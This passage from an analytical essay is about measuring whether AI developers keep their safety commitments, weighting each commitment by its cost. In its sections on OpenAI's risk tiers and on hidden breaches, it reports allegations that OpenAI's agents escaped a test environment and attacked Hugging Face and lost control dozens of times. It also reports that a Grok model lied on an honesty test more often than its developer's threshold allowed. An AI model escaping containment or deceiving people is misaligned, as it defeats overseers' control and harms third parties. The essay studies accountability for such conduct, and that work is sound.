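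One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the computing power in the fourth year. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units a year. The first reading would then require 80 units over four years and the second 20, so keeping the commitment would cost four times as much under the first reading.

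Waiting would also have made the pledge easier to keep. If OpenAI's total capacity doubled every year, five units would fall from 5% of the total in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. A promise to delay a release, by contrast, would have become harder to keep as the company grew.

OpenAI also said in its announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, and it told US senators in 2024 that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. The refusals Kahn describes are therefore better evidence about the team's budget than about OpenAI's total spending on safety. They suggest that OpenAI's leaders valued other uses of the chips more, so the cost was real, but they don't show how large it was in dollars.

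### The contract Anthropic lost

A dispute in 2026 produced several widely differing dollar figures. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which bars contractors from using its products in work for the department.

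Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) valued Anthropic's Pentagon contract at up to $200 million, which would have been only 1.4% of the company's $14 billion annual revenue even if it had all fallen in a single year. But the loss went beyond the contract. When Anthropic sued, its chief financial officer told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue might be at risk from defence work alone. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes his estimate for the whole business as "multiple billions of dollars".

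Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic lost partnerships with defence contractors but saw a surge in consumer downloads from people who sided with it. Its total sales also kept growing quickly, to $16.8 billion in the third quarter by Mowshowitz's account. Sales might have grown faster without the dispute, so this growth doesn't show that the refusal cost the company little.

The final cost also depends on the courts. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The two cases concerned separate legal grounds. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the one it lost (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

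It is doubtful whether the refusal kept a commitment, meaning a public and checkable promise made for the sake of safety. There is a case that it did, because Anthropic was defending an existing position. The restrictions were in place before the dispute, and *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’* (2026) says the Pentagon had reopened negotiations to remove them.

A developer can restrict what customers do with its models without promising to keep the restriction. The Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic among the companies that once banned military uses and then gradually reversed course. Compliance is also hard to check. When reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a deadly strike, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. A ban on surveillance also protects civil liberties at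 least as much as safety.

A cautious scorer would leave the refusal out of Anthropic's breach record unless an earlier public statement clearly promised to keep the restrictions. The refusal is still useful evidence of how much cost the company will tolerate, because the company held its position after the Pentagon threatened to punish it.

### What does a week's delay cost?

Commitments to delay a release are probably the most important ones to price, and their cost is especially uncertain. If a firm sells $52 billion worth of AI services a year, it sells $1 billion worth a week. Delaying a new model by a week can cost much less than that, because customers can go on using the old models in the meantime. If only 2% of sales depend on the new model, the delay costs $20 million in revenue, a fiftieth of the estimate that counts the whole week's sales.

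The scale is realistic, since Anthropic's third-quarter sales come to about $1.3 billion a week. The 2% is an assumption, and an outsider has little basis for choosing it over 1% or 20%. Even the company would have to guess what its customers would have done.

The true cost could be lower than $20 million if customers buy a week later instead. The firm would also spend less on running the model, although CNA reports that Anthropic must make many of its payments for computing capacity whether or not it uses the capacity.

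The cost could also be much higher if customers leave for a competitor. The Indian Express reports that a group of Anthropic's customers who together spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending roughly $900, even after accounting for those who left. Losing a customer during a delay could therefore mean much larger lost sales later. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to how its models compared with its rivals'. If he is right, falling behind can be expensive even while the old models are still on sale.

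A pause in training could also mean paying for idle chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting to owe about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $700 million a week, under its agreements with SpaceXAI alone once all the capacity is available. Very little of that would be wasted if Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers during a pause, but otherwise the payments could exceed the lost sales.

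The uncertainty is large enough to affect the ranking. If a delay costs $20 million a week, it would have to last 90 weeks to cost as much as the $1.8 billion of computing power in the earlier calculation, but at $1 billion a week it would take less than two weeks.

Developers know the most about these costs, but they have an interest in how large the costs look. A high estimate earns a company more credit for keeping a promise and can serve as an excuse for breaking one. But investors want to hear that safety won't cost them much, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for it.

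Anthropic emphasized different things to different audiences in its dispute with the Pentagon. It told the court that it could lose billions, while its public statement stressed that the designation was narrow and applied only to the use of its models as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The statements are consistent, because the court estimate allowed for customers who might read the designation more broadly. But scorers would get very different impressions of the cost depending on which statement they relied on.

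### Rankings or dollar estimates?

Ranking commitments in order of cost avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose publishing a model document costs $50,000. A week's delay then costs 400 times as much on the low estimate and 20,000 times as much on the high one, but it ranks above the document either way. A scorer can defend that order without access to the company's accounts. Developers also have less influence over the ranking, because exaggerating a commitment's cost changes the order only if it moves that commitment past another one.

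The drawback is that the ranking doesn't measure the size of the gaps between tiers. If a scorer uses the tier numbers as weights, a delay counts five times as much as a document, but only because of the chosen scale, not because of any finding about costs. The ranking also puts a week's delay in the same tier as a year-long pause. It can't show what share of its promised sacrifice a developer has borne, because that requires amounts that can be added up.

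Dollar estimates preserve those differences and allow partial credit, for example when a developer supplies half of the computing power it promised. But they look more precise than they are, and their errors carry over into the score.

Rounding costs to powers of ten may not be a reasonable compromise for a delay, because the errors could be large. The reliable developer in the earlier model, with a cost tolerance of $1 billion, would keep a promise costing $20 million about 97% of the time, but one costing $1 billion only half the time. A scorer who can't narrow the range further could publish the tier and both dollar estimates, with the assumptions behind each.

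## Deciding whether a commitment was kept, broken or withdrawn

A cost-weighted score requires an outcome for every commitment as well as a cost. Some outcomes are hard to classify because companies publish half-finished documents on the due date, dispute the meaning of their own words, or rewrite promises before anyone can hold them to the original.

### Six outcomes

Six outcomes cover most of what happens to a commitment.

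| Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|
| Kept | The developer did everything the wording required by the due date |
| Late | It did everything, but after the due date |
| Partly kept | It did a separate or measurable part of what it promised |
| Broken | It did none of it, or did what it had promised not to do |
| Withdrawn | It removed or weakened the commitment before having to honour it |
| Unknown | The commitment fell due, but outsiders can't tell which of the first four applies |

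The scorer first checks whether the commitment has come due. If it hasn't, the scorer codes it as untested if it is still in force and withdrawn if it isn't. Untested commitments need separate treatment. If the commitment is due, the scorer checks whether there is enough evidence to judge it, and codes it as unknown if there isn't. If there is enough, the scorer compares what the developer did with the wording in force on the due date.

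A commitment can count as late only if honouring it afterwards still serves its purpose. A promise to test a model before release is broken if the developer tests it a month after release, because the test was meant to inform the decision to release. The scorer also codes a promise to publish a document as broken if the document hasn't appeared by the time they close the record, but can change the code to late if it appears afterwards.

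To decide whether a commitment was fully or only partly kept, the scorer should go by what the developer promised, not what it ought to have promised. For example, OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general to add one director who would sit only on its nonprofit's board, and did so about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not the intent, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Under this rule, OpenAI fully kept the promise. If the promise was too weak, the scorer should account for that by assigning a low cost to keeping it.

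### Partial credit and disagreement between scorers

A yes-or-no code cannot record that a commitment was kept late or only in part. Coders must score a document that arrives three weeks late as if it had either arrived on time or never appeared. This loses the most information when a promise specifies a quantity. If OpenAI's safety team received 1–2% of the company's computing power instead of the promised 20%, it got 5–10% of what OpenAI had pledged. Under a yes-or-no code, that counts as zero, and so would 19%.

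Partial credit is harder to assign when there is nothing to measure. One of the White House commitments was to empower trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues gave the point if a company identified such a team and documented that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. It is already hard to decide whether resources are adequate, and deciding whether a company has met 40% or 60% of the commitment would be mostly guesswork.

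They chose yes-or-no indicators partly to limit this kind of subjectivity. They accept that this may be reductive, but point out that many small indicators can add up to a finer scale. This is a good compromise as long as the scorer sets the commitment's total weight before splitting it into indicators.

Even with this design, the two scorers initially agreed on only 363 of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who answered at random, each saying yes 53% of the time, would agree on about half the pairs. If every indicator had a right answer and the scorers made mistakes independently and equally often, this level of agreement would mean that each got about one judgement in seven wrong.

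The scorers disagreed 117 times, or on about seven of the 30 indicators for an average company. If they had settled these disagreements by tossing coins, that company's score would have had a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 3.3-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic at the top of the table. Discussion among the whole group should have been more accurate than coin tosses, so the real uncertainty from this source is probably smaller. But this estimate leaves out any mistakes that both scorers made.

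Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to ambiguous wording and to differences in how much detail the companies published. Both problems would also affect a breach record, and scorers can disagree in more ways with six codes than with two. Publishing each scorer's first code alongside the agreed one would help readers see which outcomes were contested.

### Dates and thresholds at xAI and Google

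Some cases are fairly easy to decide. xAI was among the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher reports that xAI published a draft that month consisting largely of placeholders. A more complete version followed in August, six months after the deadline. Gallagher gives no explanation from xAI for the delay.

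The commitment to publish is late. A scorer who closed the record in March 2025 would probably have coded it as partly kept, or as broken if they didn't count placeholders as a framework. Each record needs a date, and the scorer needs to revisit it.

In the August version of its framework, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. That affects how much harm the breach might cause, but the commitment was broken unless the framework exempted coding models.

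The Google case looks similar but gets a different code. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google committed to re-evaluating a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. According to Gallagher, the update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That is almost certainly a material increase.

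When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that additional safety evaluations by Google had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that for seven days Google cited the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro instead.

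The wording Gallagher quotes is a promise to evaluate, not to publish a model card at launch, so publishing the card a week late didn't break it. Google says it ran the evaluations, but nobody outside the company can check when it did so or whether they were adequate, so the outcome is unknown. Many readers will find that too generous, because Google's first and second answers seem inconsistent. That is a reason for suspicion, but a scorer who counted suspicion as a breach would have to do so for every company.

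### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the California law SB-53 at least three times that year by failing to follow its own framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the accusation and the company's response. OpenAI had published the framework in May, which covered four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no risk tier for any of them in any category.

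OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it complied with SB-53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. That gap is hard to dismiss as a technicality, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading control, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

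Whether the commitment is coded as kept, broken or withdrawn depends on its exact wording, which is looser than the accusation suggests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It also says that OpenAI publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches. A system card is OpenAI's equivalent of a model card.

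These are best treated as two commitments. The first is to use the tiers, and its outcome is unknown, because OpenAI may have used them internally or may have decided that doing so wasn't practicable. The second, to publish details of the assessments at launch, seems partly kept. OpenAI published cyber evaluations, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend), which bears on loss of control. But OpenAI didn't connect those results to the categories it had set out in May. A stricter scorer could call the second commitment broken for loss of control and kept for cyber risk.

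The scorer must also decide whether one commitment that a developer fails to honour for three models counts once or three times. Counting each model separately gives the most weight to companies that release often, but counting the commitment once treats a single failure the same as repeated ones. It seems best to keep one entry per commitment and record the share of models for which the developer honoured it.

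California has since acted against OpenAI, but its case centres on a different matter. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state announced a formal investigation in September and later served a subpoena (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). It sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists unfair competition and public nuisance law on its first page, not SB-53. The suit doesn't settle whether OpenAI owed the public a set of risk tiers.

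An earlier dispute was over wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cyber risk. The Midas Project said that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that this model couldn't, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

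Critics say OpenAI broke the commitment, but OpenAI says the condition that would trigger it was never met. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, and a scorer could do the same with safety frameworks, since developers write their own. Under this rule, the scorer would code OpenAI's commitment as broken even if the wording was ambiguous. The rule gives developers a reason to write clearly, but also to write less, because a vague two-page policy gives critics little to interpret. Wang and colleagues read the vaguer White House commitments more leniently, which is easier to defend when a government wrote the text.

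OpenAI set out its narrower reading in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have done so before the release. Clarifying a commitment on the day it falls due can have the same effect as withdrawing it.

### When a developer takes a promise back

In February 2026, Anthropic openly withdrew its commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready. It published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy without that commitment.

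Gallagher reports two explanations from inside Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A company that pauses alone falls behind while its rivals build the dangerous models anyway, so the pause hurts the company a great deal and makes nobody much safer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

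Karnofsky makes the underrated point that if a developer decides whether its own model has reached the threshold, it can avoid both breaking and withdrawing a promise by deciding that the model hasn't. Outsiders may not notice this, whereas they could see that the pledge had been dropped.

Critics mostly accept that the pressure is real but object to the conclusion. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because their investors wouldn't tolerate the cost. Gallagher argues that the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and that the remedy is binding standards for everyone. But she writes that just before SB-53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework to satisfy the law, which left its detailed commitments voluntary.

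A simpler reply is also that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. A pledge to pause that lapses if rivals keep going applies mainly when pausing requires little sacrifice, and few people would have given the company much credit for such a pledge.

The Future of Life Institute says four developers, including Anthropic, weakened or voided their pause pledges, some by adding conditions about competitors. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the board, and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to treat the criticism with care, but less reason to doubt that the changes happened, since Anthropic has publicly explained its own. GovAI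 is a research organisation with a less campaigning style, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also mentions concerns about letting companies lower their safeguards in response to competitors' releases.

Under the rules above, Anthropic's pledge counts as withdrawn, assuming none of its models had already triggered it. A scorer can treat a withdrawal as no breach, as a breach, or as a separate category. Suppose the developer in the earlier example keeps its nine commitments costing $100,000 each, but withdraws its pledge to pause, which costs $100 million, before that pledge binds.

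| Treatment of the withdrawal | Unweighted score | Score weighted by cost |
|---|---|---|
| No breach | 100% | 100% |
| Breach | 90% | 0.9% |
| Separate category | 100%, with 10% of the weight withdrawn | 100%, with 99.1% of the weight withdrawn |

A second developer leaves the same pledge in force and breaks it when it falls due. It scores 90% unweighted and 0.9% weighted by cost under all three treatments. If withdrawals don't count as breaches, the first developer scores 10 points higher than the second unweighted and about 99 points higher weighted by cost, although neither paused. Weighting by cost is meant to catch this behaviour, but a careless treatment of withdrawals makes it far easier to hide.

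The distortion also grows with the pressure on the developer. The opportunist from the earlier model keeps 88% of its $100,000 promises but only 1.8% of its $100 million promises. Suppose it never withdraws a $100,000 promise but always withdraws a $100 million promise it doesn't intend to keep. Out of 1,000 $100 million promises, it would withdraw 982 and keep 18. A scorer who counts only formal breaches would record 18 kept out of 18 and conclude the company is most reliable when the most money is at stake.

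Treating every withdrawal as a breach removes this advantage, but a developer should be able to drop promises that turn out to be pointless or harmful. This rule also penalises Anthropic relative to a company that never offered to pause, which seems counterproductive if the aim is to encourage serious commitments.

Putting withdrawn commitments in a separate category is the most informative option, as long as the scorer always publishes their weight next to the score. In the example, "100%" alone would be badly misleading, but readers are unlikely to misread "100% of the 0.9% still in force".

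The amount of notice a developer gives should also affect whether a dropped commitment is coded as withdrawn or broken. Dropping a promise two years before it could matter gives governments, customers and staff time to respond, but a developer that does so a week before releasing the model in question has in effect broken it. A scorer could require six months' notice, for example, and code any withdrawal with less notice as broken. The exact period is arbitrary, and companies currently promise much less. OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to publish material changes within 30 days of making them, so the public might learn of a withdrawal only after it has taken effect.

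A notice rule would be hard to apply to Anthropic, because outsiders rarely know how close a trigger is. The Future of Life Institute writes that in the first half of 2026, AI systems crossed thresholds that the companies considered too consequential to release without robust restrictions. Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February. The timing is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that the company had a model that would have forced it to pause.

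Developers will answer that they always reserved the right to revise their policies. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, says SB-53 itself allows a company to change its safety plan as needed, provided it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. It is unfair to accuse a company of deceit for using a right it stated at the outset. But that right also made the promise worth less from the start. And a scorer trying to infer cost tolerance learns much the same thing from a company that drops a promise as the cost rises, whether or not its policy allowed the change.

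A withdrawal may also break another promise. Gallagher notes that the major American developers promised in Seoul to maintain and adhere to their safety frameworks. A company that removes its pause commitment breaks that promise if "maintain" means preserving the framework's substance, but not if it only means having a framework.

### Breaches that outsiders can't see

All these codes depend on what becomes public. Suppose two developers each break 20 promises out of 100, but outsiders discover 18 of the breaches at the first, which is fairly open, and only six at the second, which is secretive. If the scorer counts a promise as kept unless a breach is known, the first scores 82% and the second 94%, so secrecy alone gives the second a 12-point advantage.

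Wang and colleagues made the opposite error by scoring missing evidence as zero, which overstates breaches. Coding these cases as unknown avoids both errors, but only if scorers also require evidence before coding a promise as kept. They should report the share of unknowns with the score, because a secretive company could get 100% based only on the few promises that anyone can check.

Cost weighting probably makes the problem worse, because breaches of costly commitments tend to be harder to detect. Publishing a document costs little, and anyone can see when one is missing. But the public learned that a safety team had been refused computing power only because former insiders talked to a journalist. If a company skips safeguards during internal testing, the public may never find out.

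A developer may not know whether it kept a commitment. According to the California complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face. The state also claims that OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to investigate, including publishing technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

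These are allegations, and even if all of them were true, a scorer couldn't simply add 80 breaches to OpenAI's record. Losing control of an agent breaks a commitment only if the company had promised to prevent it or to take precautions that it then skipped. The state alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies, but an internal policy isn't a public commitment. A more relevant claim is that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested these models under strict control and constant oversight. If a court agrees, a scorer would change some outcomes from unknown to broken.

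Lawsuits complete a record slowly and tend to follow disasters. Outside reviewers with access to confidential evidence could do it routinely. GovAI says its researchers have developed frameworks for such reviews, in which an independent party assesses whether a company is following its safety framework. A reviewer could confirm that Google ran its additional evaluations on Deep Think, or that a company protects its model weights as promised, without publishing anything useful to an attacker. The reviewer could also rule on disputed wording before a release, which no independent party did for GPT-5.3-Codex, and check a company's judgement that a model falls short of a threshold.

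Reviews would create another bias if only some companies accepted them, because reviewers would discover more of those companies' breaches. Reviews also can't make a weak promise stronger. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably pass Anthropic on the framework it wrote for SB-53, because the company designed that framework to be easy to follow.

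## Combining costs and outcomes into one score

Once each commitment has a cost and an outcome, the adherence score is a weighted average:

S = sum(w_i × x_i) ÷ sum(w_i)

Here x_i, the outcome of commitment i, is 1 if the developer kept the commitment, 0 if it broke it, and a fraction if it kept it late or in part. The weight w_i sets how much the commitment counts, and dividing by the sum of the weights turns them into shares of the total. The scorer leaves withdrawn and unknown commitments out of both sums and reports them separately.

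Suppose two developers, A and B, each make the same five commitments, which cost $100,000, $1 million, $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion to keep. A breaks only the $1 billion commitment, and B keeps only that one. The table shows their scores under five weightings.

| Weighting | w_i | Shares, cheapest to most expensive | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 80% | 20% |
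| Logarithm of dollars | log10 of the cost | 14%, 17%, 20%, 23%, 26% | 74% | 26% |
| Rank-sum | Position, counting up from the cheapest | 7%, 13%, 20%, 27%, 33% | 67% | 33% |
| Rank-order centroid | Average of all weights that fit the ranking | 4%, 9%, 16%, 26%, 46% | 54% | 46% |
| Dollars | The cost | 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.9%, 9%, 90% | 10% | 90% |

The two rank-based weightings need only a ranking. Roszkowska (2013), in *Rank Ordering Criteria Weighting Methods*, reviews several such formulas and argues that people are usually more confident about ranks than exact weights, and can agree on ranks more easily.

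Rank-sum weights rise in equal steps, so the five commitments get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 parts out of 15. Rank-order centroid weights rise faster. With only two commitments, the more expensive one must carry between 50% and 100% of the score. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is 75%. For n commitments, where rank 1 is the most expensive, the same reasoning gives the commitment at rank r a share of

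(1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/n) ÷ n

Decision researchers have mostly tested these formulas by simulation, checking how often they lead to the same best option as the true weights. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) found that rank-based weights were substantially better than equal weights in every case it studied, and that the centroid method beat rank-sum. But the costs here are unusually unequal. The most expensive commitment accounts for 90% of the total, and even the centroid method gives it a weight of only 46%.

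### Why A and B change places

A's score is 100% minus the most expensive commitment's share of the total weight, and B's score is that share. B therefore scores higher than A when that commitment has more than half the weight. Among the five weightings, this happens only with dollars, because the most expensive commitment costs $1 billion, about nine times as much as the other four combined.

Many weightings lie between equal weights and dollar weights. Suppose each tenfold rise in cost multiplies the weight by a fixed factor, which is 1 for equal weights and 10 for dollar weights. A leads when the factor is below about 1.93, and B leads when it is above. Two scorers who agree on every cost and outcome could therefore rank the developers differently because they chose different factors.

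Roszkowska has a similar example with five options and five criteria. One option came first with equal weights and last with rank-order centroid weights.

Centroid weights also depend on the number of commitments. If A and B had made only four, the most expensive would get 52% of the weight, and B would lead. A scorer could therefore reverse the ranking by splitting one inexpensive commitment into two, even if the developers did nothing differently.

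A different weakness of logarithmic weights is that they change with the currency unit. Measuring costs in cents instead of dollars multiplies every cost by 100. This has no effect under dollar weights, because the 100 cancels out, but it adds 2 to every logarithm, which makes logarithmic weights more equal. With logarithmic weights, A's score is 74% in dollars, 76% in cents and 70% in thousands of dollars.

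Measuring costs in millions of dollars gives an absurd result. The logarithms become −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so A scores 40% and B 60%. The $1 million promise has zero weight, and keeping the $100,000 promise lowers a developer's score by 20 points. Using the logarithm of one plus the cost prevents negative weights, but the scores still depend on the unit.

A scorer who wants logarithmic weights should instead divide each cost by a fixed reference amount before taking the logarithm, and justify why a promise that costs less than that amount is too trivial to count. With a reference of $10,000, the weights here are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the same as the rank-sum weights.

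### Cost as difficulty

Any of these weightings might seem reasonable, so the choice should depend on what the score is for. If it measures the share of promised sacrifice that a developer has made, dollar weights are correct by definition. Inferring a developer's cost tolerance is harder. The best tools for it come from educational testing, where a similar question is whether hard exam questions should earn more marks.

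The simplest relevant model is the Rasch model, which gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly as

P = exp(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + exp(θ − δ))

where θ is the person's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is one half. The formula for the reliable developer and the opportunist was already a Rasch model, with cost tolerance as ability and cost as difficulty, both on a logarithmic scale.

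According to *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, under this model the number of correct answers contains all the information needed to estimate a person's ability, so which questions they got right doesn't matter. If developers behave as the model assumes and all face the same commitments, the number each one kept contains all the information its record can provide about its cost tolerance, and weighting by cost would only make the estimate worse.

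This is because the odds of keeping a promise are exp(θ − δ), so difficulty (δ) cancels out of the ratio of two developers' odds, leaving only their tolerances (θ). For the reliable developer and the opportunist, the ratio is about 403. Changing one outcome from kept to broken therefore shifts an observer's odds between the two by that factor, whether the promise cost $100,000 or $100 million.

Under the same assumptions as in that example, a developer's estimated cost tolerance is the level at which it would be expected to keep as many promises as it did. For A, which kept four of the five, this is about $365 million. A developer that broke only the $100,000 promise would get the same estimate. B's estimate is about $270,000, even though B bore a cost of $1 billion.

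That looks wrong, but B's record would be very rare under this model. Among developers that keep exactly one of these five promises, only about one in 3,400 would keep the most expensive. Anyone who sees such a record should doubt the model before trusting the estimate. The $1 billion promise may have cost B much less than the scorer thought, or B may care a great deal about that promise for reasons unrelated to its general willingness to bear costs.

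### The closest precedent

Psychologists have already measured people's attitudes by treating the cost of an action as its difficulty. *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* (Kaiser and Wilson, 2019) revives Donald Campbell's idea that the strength of an attitude shows in the costs a person will accept to act on it. Recycling glass shows little about how much someone cares about the environment, cycling to work shows more, and refusing to own a car shows more still.

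Campbell proposed a strict version in which anyone who performs a demanding act also performs every easier one. B's record would be impossible under that rule. Kaiser and co-authors later replaced it with the Rasch model, which allows exceptions.

Two of the requirements in this work also apply to AI developers. First, the order of costs must be roughly the same for everyone, and researchers must check this against the data. A scorer could do so by comparing a cost ranking with the share of developers that keep each promise. Second, researchers must avoid circular reasoning. A cost tolerance inferred from a developer's record cannot also explain that record, so the scorer should test whether it predicts what the developer does next.

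Kaiser and Wilson tried this kind of prediction with 44 opinions and feelings about the candidates in the 1984 US presidential election. Using voters' attitudes, they correctly identified how 87% of voters later said they had voted, compared with 58% without that information. This is encouraging for Rasch scales but only weakly supports using cost, because they did not rank the 44 reactions by cost beforehand. A model with separate attitudes to Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale fitted the answers better but predicted votes almost equally well. Developers could also have more than one trait, such as a high tolerance for the costs of openness and a low tolerance for the costs of delay.

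### When difficulty matters

The Rasch argument is a good defence of the unweighted White House scores. All 16 companies faced the same 30 indicators, so if the Rasch model held and the outcomes were right, Wang and colleagues' simple count would be the best available measure of cost tolerance. Scoring missing evidence as zero is a bigger problem for those scores than the lack of weights.

The defence fails when developers make different commitments, as they do in their own safety frameworks. Suppose one developer makes only the three cheapest promises in the example, another makes only the three most expensive, and each keeps two. Both score 67% unweighted, but their estimated cost tolerances are about $3.6 million and $360 million. The scorer needs the costs to put the two records on the same scale, even though there is no reason under the Rasch model to weight promises within either record.

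Estimating tolerances from such patchy records is difficult. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) studies tests in which each person answers a small, random share of the questions, whereas developers choose their own promises and may avoid the ones they expect to break. Older results on the accuracy of the estimates assume that the numbers of people and questions both grow without limit, but only about a dozen developers have published safety frameworks. Maximum likelihood also gives no finite estimate for a developer that has kept every promise, because a higher tolerance always makes a perfect record more likely.

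### What lapses do to the weights

A stronger reason for unequal weights, even when all developers face the same commitments, is that the Rasch model does not allow for lapses. It implies that a sufficiently able person never gets an easy question wrong. Test designers deal with this by capping the probability of success below 1, and *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) describes the cap as accounting for inattention or slips. If developers lapse on 5% of their promises, the cap is 95%.

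With this cap, weighting promises by the logarithm of the shift in the odds gives the $100 million promise about 4.4 times the weight of the $100,000 one, compared with 1,000 times under dollar weights. The same method gives the five commitments 6%, 15%, 23%, 28% and 29% of the total weight, so A scores 71% and B 29%. These weights are close to rank-sum weights, though this is partly a coincidence of the numbers in the example. They level off at the top because both developers find a $1 billion promise hard to keep.

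The figure of 4.4 applies only to these two developers. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) describes the general pattern for exams. Under the Rasch model, the best weights are equal. If some questions separate strong from weak candidates more sharply than others, each question's best weight is proportional to how sharply it separates them, not to its difficulty. If candidates can guess, the best weight also depends on the candidate's ability, as Birnbaum showed in 1968.

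Lapses are the mirror image of guesses, and the same reasoning gives a simple rule. The best weight for telling apart two developers of similar cost tolerance is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + lapse rate × odds of keeping the promise, lapses aside)

A promise therefore loses weight once deliberate breaches of it become rarer than lapses. Among developers with tolerances around $1 million, the $100 million promise should get only about 1.4 times the weight of the $100,000 one. Among developers with tolerances around $1 billion, it should get about 110 times the weight, because nearly all their breaches of the $100,000 promise are lapses. The ratio never exceeds 403 in this example, so no level of tolerance would justify the 1,000 to 1 ratio that dollar weights give.

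Moderately rising weights, such as rank-sum weights, are a sensible choice for inferring cost tolerance, although no fixed set of weights is ideal for every developer.

### Bonds, manifestos and online sellers

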